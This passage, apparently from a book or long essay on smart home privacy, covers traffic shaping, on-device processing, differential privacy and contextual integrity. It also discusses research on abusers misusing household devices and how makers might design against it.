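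Ren, Dubois and colleagues tested 81 devices in the United States and Britain for *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices* (2019), and could reliably infer what the user or the device was doing from the traffic of only 30 of them. Neighbours could eavesdrop as well as internet providers. For *Peek-a-Boo* (2020), Acar, Fereidooni and colleagues identified devices and activities with more than 90 per cent accuracy from the radio signals that devices send inside the home.

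Traffic shaping can hide activity in a home from someone monitoring its network traffic. In its simplest form, the home router sends packets of equal size at a constant rate, adding dummy packets when the devices have little to send and delaying real ones when they have too much. Because the stream is steady, an observer learns nothing from its timing or volume. Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues found that about 40 kilobytes a second of extra traffic was enough to hide activity from someone who only watches. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a day, or a little over 100 a month, roughly a tenth of a one-terabyte monthly allowance.

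Hiding when a camera is active by sending data at a constant rate adds a lot of traffic, because the rate has to be high enough for the busiest moment. A camera that sends 100 kilobytes a second for five minutes a day, and nothing otherwise, needs to send 30 megabytes. Hiding those five minutes perfectly means sending at the same rate all day, which is 8.6 gigabytes, or 288 times as much.

In *Keeping the Smart Home Private with Smart(er) IoT Traffic Shaping* (2019), Apthorpe, Huang and colleagues concluded that constant padding uses too much data for what it hides. They proposed padding the traffic only for a set period when a device is active, and doing the same at random times when nothing is happening. An observer sees bursts of traffic and can't easily tell which are real. If the router produces three false bursts for every real one, an observer who picks a burst at random is right one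 time in four. More false bursts make the real ones harder to identify but use more bandwidth. Someone who knows that the family sleeps at three in the morning can still discount a burst at that hour.

Both kinds of shaping guarantee protection only against an observer who can watch traffic but not delay or drop packets. Unless the router also hides the destinations, the provider still knows which companies' devices are in the house. Shaping has no effect on what those companies receive. It does fit the rule about cause and effect, since it removes exactly the variation in traffic that reveals the household's activity, and a researcher can measure how often an observer guesses right. But the household should decide how much bandwidth to use to hide its bedtimes, and few if any home routers give it that choice.

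### Keeping data on the device

Keeping a recording on the device is the surest way to stop strangers from hearing it. With on-device processing, a chip inside the speaker or camera analyses the sound or picture, and at most the result leaves the house. A speaker that can recognise "turn off the lamp" by itself does not need to send the words to a server. Because the company never receives the recording, a thief cannot steal it from the company, a contractor cannot open it, and a court cannot order the company to hand it over.

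Companies often adopt privacy measures that solve only part of the problem. Amazon let owners of a few Echo models have their speech transcribed on the device, so that the company received only the text. A transcript of a quarrel reveals less than a recording, but it still shows what was said. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew even this option as it introduced a new version of its assistant that relies on generative AI running on its servers, as Harding reported for Ars Technica in *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon starting on March 28* (2025).

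Owners who rely on on-device processing depend on software that they cannot inspect and that the maker can replace overnight. Outsiders can check it to a limited extent, because encryption does not hide how much data a device sends. A speaker that sends only a few hundred bytes after a minute's conversation cannot have sent the recording. Outsiders have to repeat this check after each update. On-device processing also means that the data must be protected in the home. If the device stores its recordings, anyone who takes control of it, as Kimwolf's operators did with photo frames, may be able to reach them.

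Processing data on the device does not prevent harm that comes from the result. A modern version of BinCam, the kitchen bin with a camera, could classify the recycling inside its lid and delete the picture at once. Nobody would see the rubbish, but the result would still go to Facebook, and Morozov's complaint about the points would be just as strong.

### Differential privacy

Some organisations need information about many homes as a group but have no reason to collect it about any single home. To plan for demand, for example, an electricity supplier might want to know what share of 10,000 homes are empty at noon. If each home's thermostat reported whether the home was empty, the supplier would hold a list of empty houses.

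In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way round this for surveys on embarrassing subjects, which was to have people give randomised answers. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, makes the protection precise. In the version that suits a connected device, the device runs a random procedure M that turns its true answer into the one it reports. The procedure is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for any two possible true answers x and x′ and any report y,

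Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y].

No report can be more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. When ε is zero, the report carries no information about the true answer, and the larger ε is, the more a report can reveal. The guarantee holds no matter how much the person reading the report already knows about the house.

Suppose each thermostat gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. An empty house then reports "yes" three times as often as an occupied one, so e^ε is 3 and ε is ln 3, about 1.1. Someone who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a particular house was empty should raise that to 56 per cent on seeing a "yes", or lower it to 12.5 per cent on seeing a "no". The supplier learns something about each house, but a burglar who used the list to find empty houses would often be wrong.

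The supplier can still get its total. If a share p of the homes are empty, the share r that report "yes" is

r = 3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2.

When 30 per cent of homes are empty, 40 per cent report "yes". The supplier recovers the 30 per cent by reversing the formula, p = 2r − 1/2. In a sample of 10,000, the reported share has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and reversing the formula doubles that to about one point. So the estimate will usually fall between 28 and 32 per cent. If every home in the sample answered truthfully, the standard error would be a little under half a point, so the noise reduces precision as much as discarding nearly four fifths of the homes would.

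The published total would be far more accurate if the supplier collected the true answers and added noise only to that total. At the same ε, noise of one or two homes in 10,000 would be enough. But the supplier would then hold the list of empty houses. For households that don't trust the supplier with that list, adding the noise in the thermostat is worth the lost precision.

Repetition weakens the protection quickly. If the thermostat reports every day for thirty days, with fresh noise each time, the thirty values of ε add up to a worst-case total of about 33. One set of reports can then be up to 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, times as likely as another, which is no practical limit. If a house is empty every day at noon, its thermostat will report "yes" on about 22 or 23 of the thirty days. Anyone who takes the majority answer will be right about such a house 99.7 per cent of the time.

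When Google collected statistics from its Chrome browser, its engineers had to prevent repeated reports from averaging away the noise that protected users' answers. *RAPPOR* (2014), by Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, describes having the software draw a noisy answer once, store it, and base all later reports on it. This works well for facts that stay the same, but whether a house is empty at noon changes from day to day, and the reports can reveal the pattern of changes.

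A claim that a product uses differential privacy means little unless the maker also states the value of ε, what it covers and how often the device reports. Differential privacy has the firmest guarantee of any measure discussed here, because the guarantee is a theorem and a tester can check whether the software adds the right noise. It meets Sarewitz and Nelson's demand for uncontroversial criteria less well, because no theorem determines how large an ε a household should accept. A supplier that wants precise figures will prefer a larger ε than a family that wants to hide its habits.

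The theorem also does not restrict what people do with the total. If the supplier publishes that nine in ten homes on one estate are empty at noon, a burglar learns where to go, and would have learned it even if any one house had been left out. Differential privacy limits how much a household adds to its own risk by taking part, but it does not address a resident's objection to anyone counting empty houses at all.

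## What is lost when privacy is written as a technical specification?

Before an engineer could write the thermostat's specification, somebody had to decide that the problem was how much the count of empty houses reveals about each house, rather than whether the supplier should be counting them at all. The design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber explained in 1973 why such a decision is a moral and political choice, even when the people making it think they are only describing the facts.

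### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber contrasted "tame" problems with "wicked" ones. Identifying an unknown compound is a tame problem because a chemist knows what would count as an answer and can tell when the work is done. Street crime is a wicked problem. People attribute it to too few police or too many, inadequate laws, a lack of opportunity or the number of guns, and each explanation points to a different remedy. A wicked problem therefore has no final formulation, because describing it already involves choosing what kind of remedy to look for.

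Mould in a block of rented flats is a similar problem. If tenants cause it by drying clothes indoors with the windows shut, the landlord can fit humidity sensors that remind them to open a window. If they can't afford to heat the rooms, they need cheaper heat or lower rent. If the outer walls are cold because they are uninsulated, the landlord needs to insulate them. Inspecting the walls might rule out one of these causes, but damp often has several at once, and whoever decides which to tackle also decides who has to change and who pays. The sensor's specification will leave out the other causes and the choice between them. It will assume that tenants need to open their windows and set technical requirements such as battery life.

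Rittel and Webber also held that answers to wicked problems are better or worse rather than true or false, and that people with different interests will judge them differently. If the reminders halve the mould, the landlord may call them a success, while a tenant who has to open the windows in January may not. Each attempted solution also changes the problem. Once the sensors are in place, the landlord has a record of which flats were humid and could use it to refuse repairs.

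Like the objection to the smart speaker, the privacy problem the sensors create can be formulated in more than one way. One tenant may want encryption, another may want limits on what the landlord can learn about when people shower, and a third may want the sensor removed from the bathroom. An engineer who includes only encryption in the specification has also decided whose objection counts.

Not every privacy problem is wicked. Shared factory passwords were close to a tame problem, because only attackers had a reason to keep them. Most products involve both kinds of problem. Rittel and Webber thought it morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as a tame one, or to tame it too early. But they observed that planners stop work on wicked problems when they run out of time, money or patience, which was the normal condition of the start-ups VIRT-EU studied. A team has to settle on a formulation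 to finish a product, so what it leaves out when it stops matters a great deal.

### Five abstraction traps

Engineers deliberately ignore a system's surroundings and describe it by its inputs and outputs. This is called abstraction, and computer science depends on it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" into which abstraction leads people who try to make machine learning (software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions) fair. The paper is not about household devices, so the device examples below extend its argument.

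"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" uses as its main example software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Its designers may guarantee that using the scores will keep racial disparities below some limit. But judges make the decisions, and if they follow the scores only some of the time, the guarantee no longer holds for the defendants. This is the framing trap, in which designers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. The maker of a connected lock for an elderly person's home could fall into it by giving each visiting carer a separate code and promising that the log will show who came in. If carers lend each other their codes when the rota changes at short notice, the lock will still work as designed, but the log could name the wrong person on a day when money goes missing.

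The portability trap comes from engineers' preference for reusable solutions. Selbst and colleagues recall the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, partly because their designers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. A smart speaker's delete button can fail in a similar way when the speaker is used in a new setting. Its designers assumed that the account holder is one of the people who talk to the speaker, which is usually true in a family home. In a care home, the manager may hold the account and so be able to listen to what residents have said and choose what to erase.

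Designers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a mathematical definition as the whole of a social idea. Dismissing an employee may be legal or illegal depending on the employer's reason, although the employee loses the job either way. A measure of outcomes alone therefore misses part of what people mean by fairness. Privacy, too, depends on how people act as well as on the result. An ε of 1.1 describes the same protection whether the electricity supplier asked residents before counting empty homes or never told them, because the formula doesn't include whether anyone asked. In *Rethinking Fairness*, Lindsay Weinberg (2022) reviewed 58 critical works on fairness in machine learning and found a related complaint, that a tool can satisfy a statistical measure of fairness even if nobody has asked whether its purpose is just.

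A new technology can also change how people around it behave, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Suppose a daughter fits a motion sensor in her father's flat to know if he stops moving. She used to phone every evening, but now she checks the app and calls less often. He knows she worries, so he makes sure to walk past the sensor when he feels ill. The sensor detects his movement correctly, but she now knows less about him than before.

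Designers fall into the solutionism trap when they start from a technology and work outwards without ever asking whether to build it. A connected pill dispenser helps a patient who forgets to take medicine. But if the patient has stopped because the pills cause dizziness, the dispenser will send a doctor accurate reports of missed doses, while the patient needs a conversation and perhaps a different prescription. Selbst and colleagues recommend asking whether to build the technology first and asking the framing question last, the reverse of the order in which they present the traps.

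Their paper argues with examples and doesn't measure how often designers fall into any of the traps. A critic could also use it against any product, since every design leaves something out. Selbst and colleagues accept that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one. For the lock, the social element could be the rota. If the care agency could reassign a code within a minute, carers would have less reason to lend theirs, so including part of the social context can lead to better engineering.

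### Contextual integrity

An engineer who accepts this advice still needs to know which parts of the surroundings matter for privacy. One answer is contextual integrity, the theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, set out an early version in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), building on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of social life have different standards of justice. Patients expect a doctor to share their diagnosis with a specialist but not with their employer.

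Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, argues that people are disturbed by information going where it should not, rather than by the loss of secrecy or of control over information. A complete description of an information flow has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition under which the sender transfers it, which Nissenbaum calls the "transmission principle". For example, when someone applies for a mortgage, a credit bureau sends the applicant's credit report to the bank on the condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. Changing any one of the five parts may make the flow objectionable, as when the bureau sends the report to the applicant's landlord, or to the bank without the waiver.

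Nissenbaum insists that none of the five parameters is enough on its own. Lawmakers have tried to protect privacy by listing "sensitive" kinds of information, or by giving people control over their data. Under contextual integrity, control is only one of many possible conditions on sharing information. Others include confidentiality, a legal duty to report, and an exchange in which both sides reveal the same things.

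A flow can break an existing norm without being wrong, and Nissenbaum gives cheap new forms of communication as an example of welcome disruption. She judges a new flow by comparing it with the old one at three levels: who gains and who loses, wider values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting itself. Lax access to medical records, for example, harms the patients whom it embarrasses and also harms health care, because people who fear exposure may avoid treatment.

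### One thermostat, three recipients

Suppose that every ten minutes, a tenant's smart thermostat records the room temperature and whether the boiler is running. In one cold week, the heating comes on at half past six each morning and at five each evening, then stays off from Friday night until Sunday night. The thermostat sends the same week's readings to a heating engineer, the landlord and an insurer.

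The engineer sees that the boiler ran for three hours on Wednesday while the room barely warmed, and suspects a faulty pump. The landlord learns that the tenant goes away at weekends, and in another week might learn that the tenant keeps the flat at 14 degrees and is perhaps short of money. The insurer sees that the home was left unheated in frosty weather, which could be a reason to raise the premium or dispute a later claim for a burst pipe.

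| | To the engineer | To the landlord | To the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Thermostat | Thermostat | Thermostat |
| Subject | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Type of information | Temperature and boiler activity | Temperature and boiler activity | Temperature and boiler activity |
| Recipient | Engineer | Landlord | Insurer |
| Condition of transfer | The tenant has reported a fault | A clause in the lease allows monitoring | The tenant gets a lower premium |

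A rule might require a thermostat to encrypt its readings whenever it sends them. A tester would apply the rule by checking whether anyone on the route could read the message. The thermostat passes whether it sends the readings to the engineer, the landlord or the insurer, because the check doesn't depend on who receives them or why, and the three flows differ only in those respects. Stronger encryption doesn't help, since any rule based only on the state of the channel must give the same verdict for all three. A ban on sending sensitive information fails for a similar reason. If room temperature counts as sensitive, the engineer can't get the readings needed to mend the boiler, and if it doesn't, the insurer can receive every reading.

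A list of approved recipients would separate the three, but someone has to decide who belongs on it, and encryption cannot make that decision. The list also leaves out conditions on how the data is used. The tenant may be glad for the engineer to have the readings this week and annoyed if the engineer uses them next year to sell a new boiler. If the landlord hired the engineer, and the engineer mentions to the landlord over the telephone that the flat seems to be empty at weekends, the engineer is sending a new flow of information that no setting on the thermostat covers.

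Another common requirement is that a device collect only the data needed for its purpose. Nissenbaum points out that this rule is circular, since the organisation that collects the data usually gets to state the purpose. An insurer whose stated purpose is to price the risk of burst pipes could honestly say it needs every reading.

Nissenbaum's comparison also includes the scheme's effects on tenants and the purpose of a tenancy. The insurer's scheme might prevent some floods and save the tenant some money, but people who can't afford to heat their homes would probably pay more for insurance, and a tenancy is supposed to give someone a home in which the landlord and other businesses leave them alone. For these reasons, a designer might replace the stream of readings with a single warning when the room falls below five degrees, sent first to the tenant and then, if nobody responds, to the landlord.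 This would keep most of the benefit and reveal little about the tenant's weekends. An engineer could build it as easily as the original, but improving the encryption would not have led to it.

### Surveys of smart home norms

All of this assumes that somebody knows what the norms are. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues ran a survey to find out, reported in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018). They combined eight devices as senders, eight recipients, nine types of information and twelve conditions, plus the absence of any condition, into 7,488 possible information flows. They then dropped those that made little sense, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate. They recruited 2,000 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and kept the 1,731 who passed an attention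 check. These people rated 3,840 flows on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). Each person rated about eighty, all involving the same device and the same type of information. The survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours.

Most flows scored below zero. Average scores varied much more across pairs of recipient and condition (−1.53 to 1.38) than across pairs of device and information type (−0.87 to −0.23). This supports Nissenbaum's view that a list of sensitive data cannot define privacy. The questionnaire may explain part of the difference, though, because each person compared recipients and conditions side by side on one page but never compared two devices.

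Advertising was the most disliked purpose, with average scores between −1.51 and −1.24 depending on the recipient. Keeping the information indefinitely also scored lower than sending it with no condition. The owner's consent raised the score above zero for every recipient, and an emergency did so for nearly all. The device still mattered somewhat, since people minded less when a refrigerator reported its owner's eating habits than when other devices did.

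Promising anonymity, promising not to store the information and offering a price discount each made a statistically significant difference in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons. This matters for how makers write requirements, because the developers at the London showcase had anonymised their data so that they would not have to "do ethics". Anonymity could still have had a modest effect that the survey was too small to detect. About 37 people answered each question, and because the researchers made hundreds of comparisons, they counted a difference only if chance alone would produce it less than about once in 12,000 times. Consent, notice and emergencies passed the same test in at least 85 per cent of comparisons, so their effects were clearly larger.

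Apthorpe and colleagues suggest that manufacturers run such surveys before they release a product, and the $2,800 cost is a small part of most development budgets. But the respondents were not representative of Americans. Nearly half were between 25 and 34, and fewer than one in a hundred were 75 or older. The survey did not include landlords, insurers or repairers among the possible recipients of the information, so a thermostat maker would have to ask about those separately. Every question was about information on the device's owner. The researchers considered asking about spouses, children, roommates and guests but left them out to keep the survey short.

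Later surveys have filled some of these gaps. *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked 761 people in the United States to judge short invented situations involving bystanders, some from the owner's position and some from the bystander's. As in 2018, the recipient and the purpose affected people's judgments most. Participants found records of device use more acceptable than audio or video, and those judging as owners preferred different protections from those judging as bystanders. This suggests that a maker who asks only owners will build the protections that owners want. However, participants only imagined these situations, and a real guest also has to decide whether to offend the host by objecting.

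### Norms that software can check

An engineer could reply that the encryption rule had too few variables and should be replaced with a better one. Computer scientists have worked on such rules for two decades, and Nissenbaum has helped them. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum expressed norms in a formal logic that can refer to past and future events, and used it to write down parts of American law on medical, financial and children's data.

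A norm for the thermostat might read

send(thermostat, r, q, readings) → engineer(r, q) ∧ (¬closed(q) **since** reported(q)).

In words, the thermostat may send the readings about tenant q to recipient r only if r is the engineer assigned to q's repair, q has reported a fault, and nobody has closed the repair since. If the tenant reports a fault on Monday and the engineer closes the repair on Thursday, the software allows the engineer's request on Tuesday but refuses one on Friday. It always refuses requests from the landlord and the insurer.

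This rule separates the three flows that the encryption rule treated alike, so at least some specifications can take account of context. He, Reitinger and colleagues (2024) note that people often find access controls of this kind too complicated to use at home, though better design might reduce that difficulty. The rule also covers only messages that pass through the software, so it does not cover the engineer's telephone call to the landlord. The reply is hardest to defend when people disagree about the norm, when the norm changes, or when nobody has asked the people it affects.

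People often disagree even about thermostats. Apthorpe and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey that asked 461 American adults about a thermostat that might cut their energy bills in return for data about some of their activities at home. The exchange was unacceptable to 55 per cent and acceptable to 27 per cent. A formal rule can let each household choose, which settles the matter if its members agree. It can't settle a disagreement between a tenant who sees the flat as a home and a landlord who sees it as a property to maintain, because the software has to apply one person's description of the flat. An average score also hides such disagreement, since a score of zero could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the respondents strongly approve and half strongly object.

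In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis doubts that the theory can decide such cases. He imagines a neutral American judge applying it to Google. The theory's supporters compare a search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' records confidential. But a public library also asks for a driving licence before it issues a card, so the same comparison would let Google demand identification from everyone who searches. Google, its advertisers and the owners of the websites it lists would each describe the setting differently, and Diamantis argues that the party with the better lawyers will tend to win. A thermostat maker writes the rule itself, so it doesn't have to win that argument.

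Software that checks norms usually leaves out the part of contextual integrity meant for such disputes. Diamantis reports that when Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum surveyed computer science papers that used the theory, they found none whose technical work drew on its moral evaluation. The papers took the norms as given and worked on describing or enforcing them. That is reasonable for a programmer implementing a medical privacy law that a legislature has already debated. It is riskier for household devices because, as Nissenbaum notes of daily life in general, explicit norms cover only a fraction of the possible information flows.

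Privacy norms also change, while a rule written into a device stays the same until somebody updates it. Selbst and colleagues warn against fixing contested ideas in code for this reason. Repeating the survey every few years and revising the rule may not solve the problem, because people's answers can reflect what companies have already done. In 2018, people who owned a connected device were slightly more tolerant of nearly every kind of sharing than people who did not, though the survey can't show whether owning a device made them tolerant or tolerant people bought devices. *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026) shows how apparent acceptance can be resignation. Asked whether a device's data practices matched what they had expected, one participant answered, "yes, I think that all smart devices are using and abusing our data." A program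 that compared practices with expectations would record a match. Other participants lost trust in their devices because the devices sent out so much data, or because they thought the maker had broken norms of consent.

Diamantis expects companies to exploit this by changing their practices a little at a time, so that no single step is large enough to provoke protest and each becomes the standard for the next. Diamantis is predicting how courts would behave, has no cases in which they did, and concedes that every rival theory of privacy may be worse. But the mechanism is plausible for software too, because an engineer wrongly blocked by a rule complains the same day, while a tenant may never find out that a rule wrongly let the insurer in. Nissenbaum would reply that entrenched practice only starts the inquiry, and that people must still judge it against fairness and the purposes of the home.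 That judgment can protect the tenant only if somebody makes it, and a program that compares messages with a list of norms does not.

People whom nobody asked are even harder to protect, because their objections appear in neither the rule nor the survey behind it. According to Diamantis, Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte argued in 2020 that the concerns of vulnerable groups are missed in an analysis based on general norms. The 2018 survey shows how that could happen. The owner's immediate family was the most acceptable recipient, with average scores between 0.49 and 1.38, so a maker might reasonably conclude that family members should see the readings by default. That default would endanger someone whose partner uses the device to monitor them.

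*Who Cares?* shows that researchers can ask some of the people who were missing, and *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons* goes further by asking people where norms about connected devices come from and who takes part in setting them. The Chinese product teams said they lacked the resources to do research with older people, children and domestic workers. Surveying 1,731 adults cost $2,800, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation, but those groups are also hardest to find on cheap online panels.

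## Do technical protections work when the threat is someone in the household?

Letting family members see a device's readings is a sensible default only if nobody in the family means harm. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of devices or accounts to monitor, control or harass someone, often a partner. It rarely requires breaking into anything, because the abuser has often bought the device, set it up or learned the password.

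When someone logs in to a connected camera, the maker's server checks the password and allows everything the account permits. The check shows only that the person knows the password, but designers infer that this person is the account holder, that the account holder is entitled to use the camera, and that an entitled user won't use it against the people in the room. Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, call this the "authentication model" and describe how abusive partners satisfy it. Some installed the device and still maintain it. Others persuade or force the survivor to share the password, or know enough about the survivor's life to guess it. Because the server receives a valid login in each case, a longer password doesn't help, and encryption doesn't keep the camera's pictures from the abuser.

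Hutchings, in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, points out that a company selling a tracking product verifies the buyer's credit card but not the consent of the person being tracked. The terms of service may forbid tracking people without their consent, but the product does not check for consent.

Misuse by people close to a device's owner is common. *Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices* (2023) surveyed 483 people and found that 43 per cent had experienced unauthorised use of a device and at least 19 per cent had experienced misuse, meaning unauthorised use that caused harm. These figures include friends and relatives as well as partners. Whether a use was harmful depended heavily on the people involved, which makes harm hard for software to judge.

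### What security researchers left out

A threat model is a designer's stated assumptions about who may attack a system, how, and for what. Slupska (2019), in *Safe at Home*, reviewed the threat models in forty academic papers on smart home security and found partner violence "almost entirely absent". Only 16 of the papers named possible attackers, most often people working remotely over a network or unspecified outsiders. Seven papers considered "insiders", meaning employees of the company that made or ran the device. The most common threats in the papers were network attacks, such as eavesdropping and replay attacks, in which someone records a valid message and sends it again.

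Only one paper, an analysis of a smart lock, addressed the danger. It described how someone might still be able to open the door for a while after the owner withdrew their access. But it dismissed the flaw as unlikely to matter in practice, because co-owners could remove each other anyway, and advised owners not to share control with anyone they did not "trust immensely". That advice is little use to couples, who usually do trust each other immensely when they install a lock together. Slupska and Tanczer object that it also makes the possible victim responsible for preventing the abuse.

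Forty papers are a small sample, and Slupska kept only those that others had cited, so newer work was less likely to be included. Still, the omission is a clear case of the framing trap, because the researchers defined the system as the device and its network and left out the household.

### Abusers who use the ordinary controls

Research with survivors suggests that the forty papers focused on the wrong skills as well as the wrong people. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held focus groups with 39 survivors in New York and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Twenty participants described abusers who had paid for the survivor's devices, and 27 described abusers who controlled the survivor's accounts, often through a shared phone plan. One woman's husband had registered her phone in his name,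 and the phone company would not let her change the registration.

Freed and colleagues call this kind of abuser a "UI-bound adversary", someone who has logged in successfully and uses only the screens and buttons of the user interface (UI). Software updates offer no protection because this person doesn't exploit any software flaw. Freed and colleagues suggest adding a safety review to the design process, in which an engineer examines a new feature from an abuser's point of view. If an app shows its user's recent locations on the opening screen, for example, the reviewer might recommend removing them, because they would be useful to an abuser and most other people would hardly miss them.

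In later work, Turk and Hutchings (2025) question whether "bound" is the right word. For *Spy-oT*, they gave connected household devices to 25 people with varying technical skill and asked them to think aloud while looking for ways to misuse them. Of the 45 initial approaches recorded, 23 began with the interface, 19 with handling the device, and only three with an idea the participant wanted to try. Some participants attempted technical attacks, most of which were not feasible. One plan, to load malicious software through a charging port, failed because the port carried no data.

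Turk and Hutchings therefore propose a "functionality-enabled" adversary, who gets the idea for the abuse from the device's features, in addition to the UI-bound one. A designer can respond to abusers who are limited by the interface by hiding an option or making it harder to reach. When the features prompt the abuse, the designer also has to ask whether the device should have them, for instance whether a doorbell should let its account holder watch the front step live from anywhere.

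The participants were not abusive partners, and the researchers had asked them to look for misuses. They had two hours, while an abuser has months and a particular person in mind. The study can't show what abusers do, but it shows how quickly people without special skills find harmful uses. That fits Hutchings's view, taken from criminology, that offending depends partly on opportunity, so designers should treat abuse as something any user might do.

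### What survivors can do about it

Survivors have trouble even establishing that a device is involved. For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed three survivors and 17 people who support survivors in the United States. The interviewees described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices, and the researchers identified 21 barriers to coping with it. Hidden trackers came up in 14 of the 20 interviews, hidden cameras in 13, and cameras the survivor knew about in 11.

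Couples sometimes agreed to buy these cameras for an ordinary reason, such as watching a child or a pet. Survivors later realised that the camera was the only way their abusers could have known about private conversations. The devices seldom provided proof. Thermostats, for example, typically did not show who had changed the temperature. One survivor's partner said he had no access to their video doorbell, but she found his phone listed in its settings as an authorised device. The doorbell kept a record of live viewing, but he could delete entries before she saw them.

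Engineers could remove some of these barriers by listing every connected phone where all residents can see it and by preventing anyone from deleting the viewing record. Other barriers have little to do with the device. Stephenson and colleagues found that stopping the abuse is "all but impossible" for survivors who still live with the abuser. Many are also going through a divorce, a custody dispute or a move, and one adviser described having to explain how to connect a router to people already dealing with these problems. Some survivors still felt watched after a mechanic searched their car and found nothing.

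Most of the 20 interviewees were white women in the American Midwest, and only three had experienced the abuse themselves. The 39 instances include only abuse that somebody had recognised, so they probably underrepresent devices that people don't suspect.

Support organisations publish guides to privacy settings. Slupska and Tanczer consider the guides useful but object that they give exhausted people more to do. They cite the criminologists Bridget Harris and Delanie Woodlock, who call this burden "safety work" and argue that it encourages people to blame survivors for using a device at all.

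### A smart lock and four questions

Slupska and Tanczer want makers to take on more of this work, and they use threat modelling, a standard engineering method, to show how. In a 2014 book, the security engineer Adam Shostack reduced the method to four questions: what are you building, what can go wrong, what should you do about it, and did you do a decent job? Slupska and Tanczer apply these questions to an imaginary smart lock based on a real product, the August lock.

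**What are you building?** The lock is a knob that fits over an ordinary deadbolt on the inside of the door. A phone app controls it by Bluetooth and exchanges data with the maker's server over Wi-Fi. People can press a button in the app, or set the lock to open when their phone comes near. The system records who opens and locks the door. Whoever sets it up becomes an Owner. Owners can read this record, invite other people as Owners or Guests, remove any of them, and limit the hours when a Guest can enter. Guests can open the door but can't read the record.

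Slupska and Tanczer begin their analysis of a smart lock with an abusive partner, where a conventional analysis would begin with a burglar who intercepts the signal between phone and lock. The partner might own the lock, use the survivor's phone or account, damage the lock, or rely on a poor default setting that lets anyone on the home Wi-Fi control it. The partner could then lock the survivor out, get in after a separation, or read the lock's log to learn when the survivor comes and goes. The partner could also unlock the door remotely to make the survivor doubt the lock, and a survivor with only a Guest account could not check the log to see what had happened.

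An Owner who does most of these things is using the lock as its makers intended. Slupska and Tanczer cite research showing that men are more likely than women to set up and maintain smart home devices. Giving control of the lock to whoever sets it up therefore gives more men than women that control in practice, even though the rule looks neutral.

Slupska and Tanczer propose 19 measures and concede that some could also help abusers. Working through six of them shows how often a measure's effect depends on who uses it.

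| Measure | How it could protect a survivor | How it could help an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has equal rights over the lock | The survivor no longer depends on the partner for access | The partner gains the same rights over a lock that the survivor set up |
| All users must approve important changes | The partner can't remove the survivor alone | The partner can block their own removal |
| Anyone inside the home can reset the lock | The survivor can regain control after the partner leaves | A partner who still lives there can erase the survivor's access |
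| Nobody can alter the entry record | The record can prove a breach of a court order | The survivor can't delete their own movements |
| Users get a notice when someone reads the record | The survivor learns that the partner is checking | The partner learns that the survivor is gathering evidence |
| Logging in requires a second proof, such as a code sent to a phone | A guessed password is no longer enough | A partner who controls the phone also controls the login |

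Some of these problems have no purely technical solution. Suppose a couple share a smart lock and have one account each, with equal rights. If either can remove the other, the abuser can remove the survivor, and if both have to agree, the abuser can refuse. A rule that favours one of them has to rely on something in the lock's records, such as who set it up, and that is more likely to have been the man. No rule based only on the accounts can identify the abuser, because the accounts don't record who is abusive.

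That information has to come from outside the lock. Slupska and Tanczer suggest that the company remove an Owner when a court orders it in a domestic abuse case. They admit this would be difficult, since both partners may allege abuse, and companies have neither the experience nor the authority to decide between them. Security engineers also dislike letting outsiders change who owns an account, because an attacker might exploit such procedures. Survivors would also have to go to court before the company removed the Owner.

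Makers can avoid some of these dilemmas by leaving out features. If a lock keeps no record of entries, neither partner can use it to track the other, and if it can't be opened remotely, an absent partner can't tamper with it. Slupska and Tanczer propose letting users switch off remote control and refuse data collection that the product doesn't need. But without an entry record, a household also loses evidence that an abuser broke a court order, and makers advertise remote control as a reason to buy the lock.

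**Did you do a decent job?** Slupska and Tanczer acknowledge that they examined one imaginary device, drew its threats from interviews and similar studies rather than from statistics, and did not test the measures. Testing them properly would require trying each feature at least twice, once with the survivor as the Owner and once with the abuser as the Owner. The first trial alone would miss everything in the table's last column.

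### Better questions for engineers

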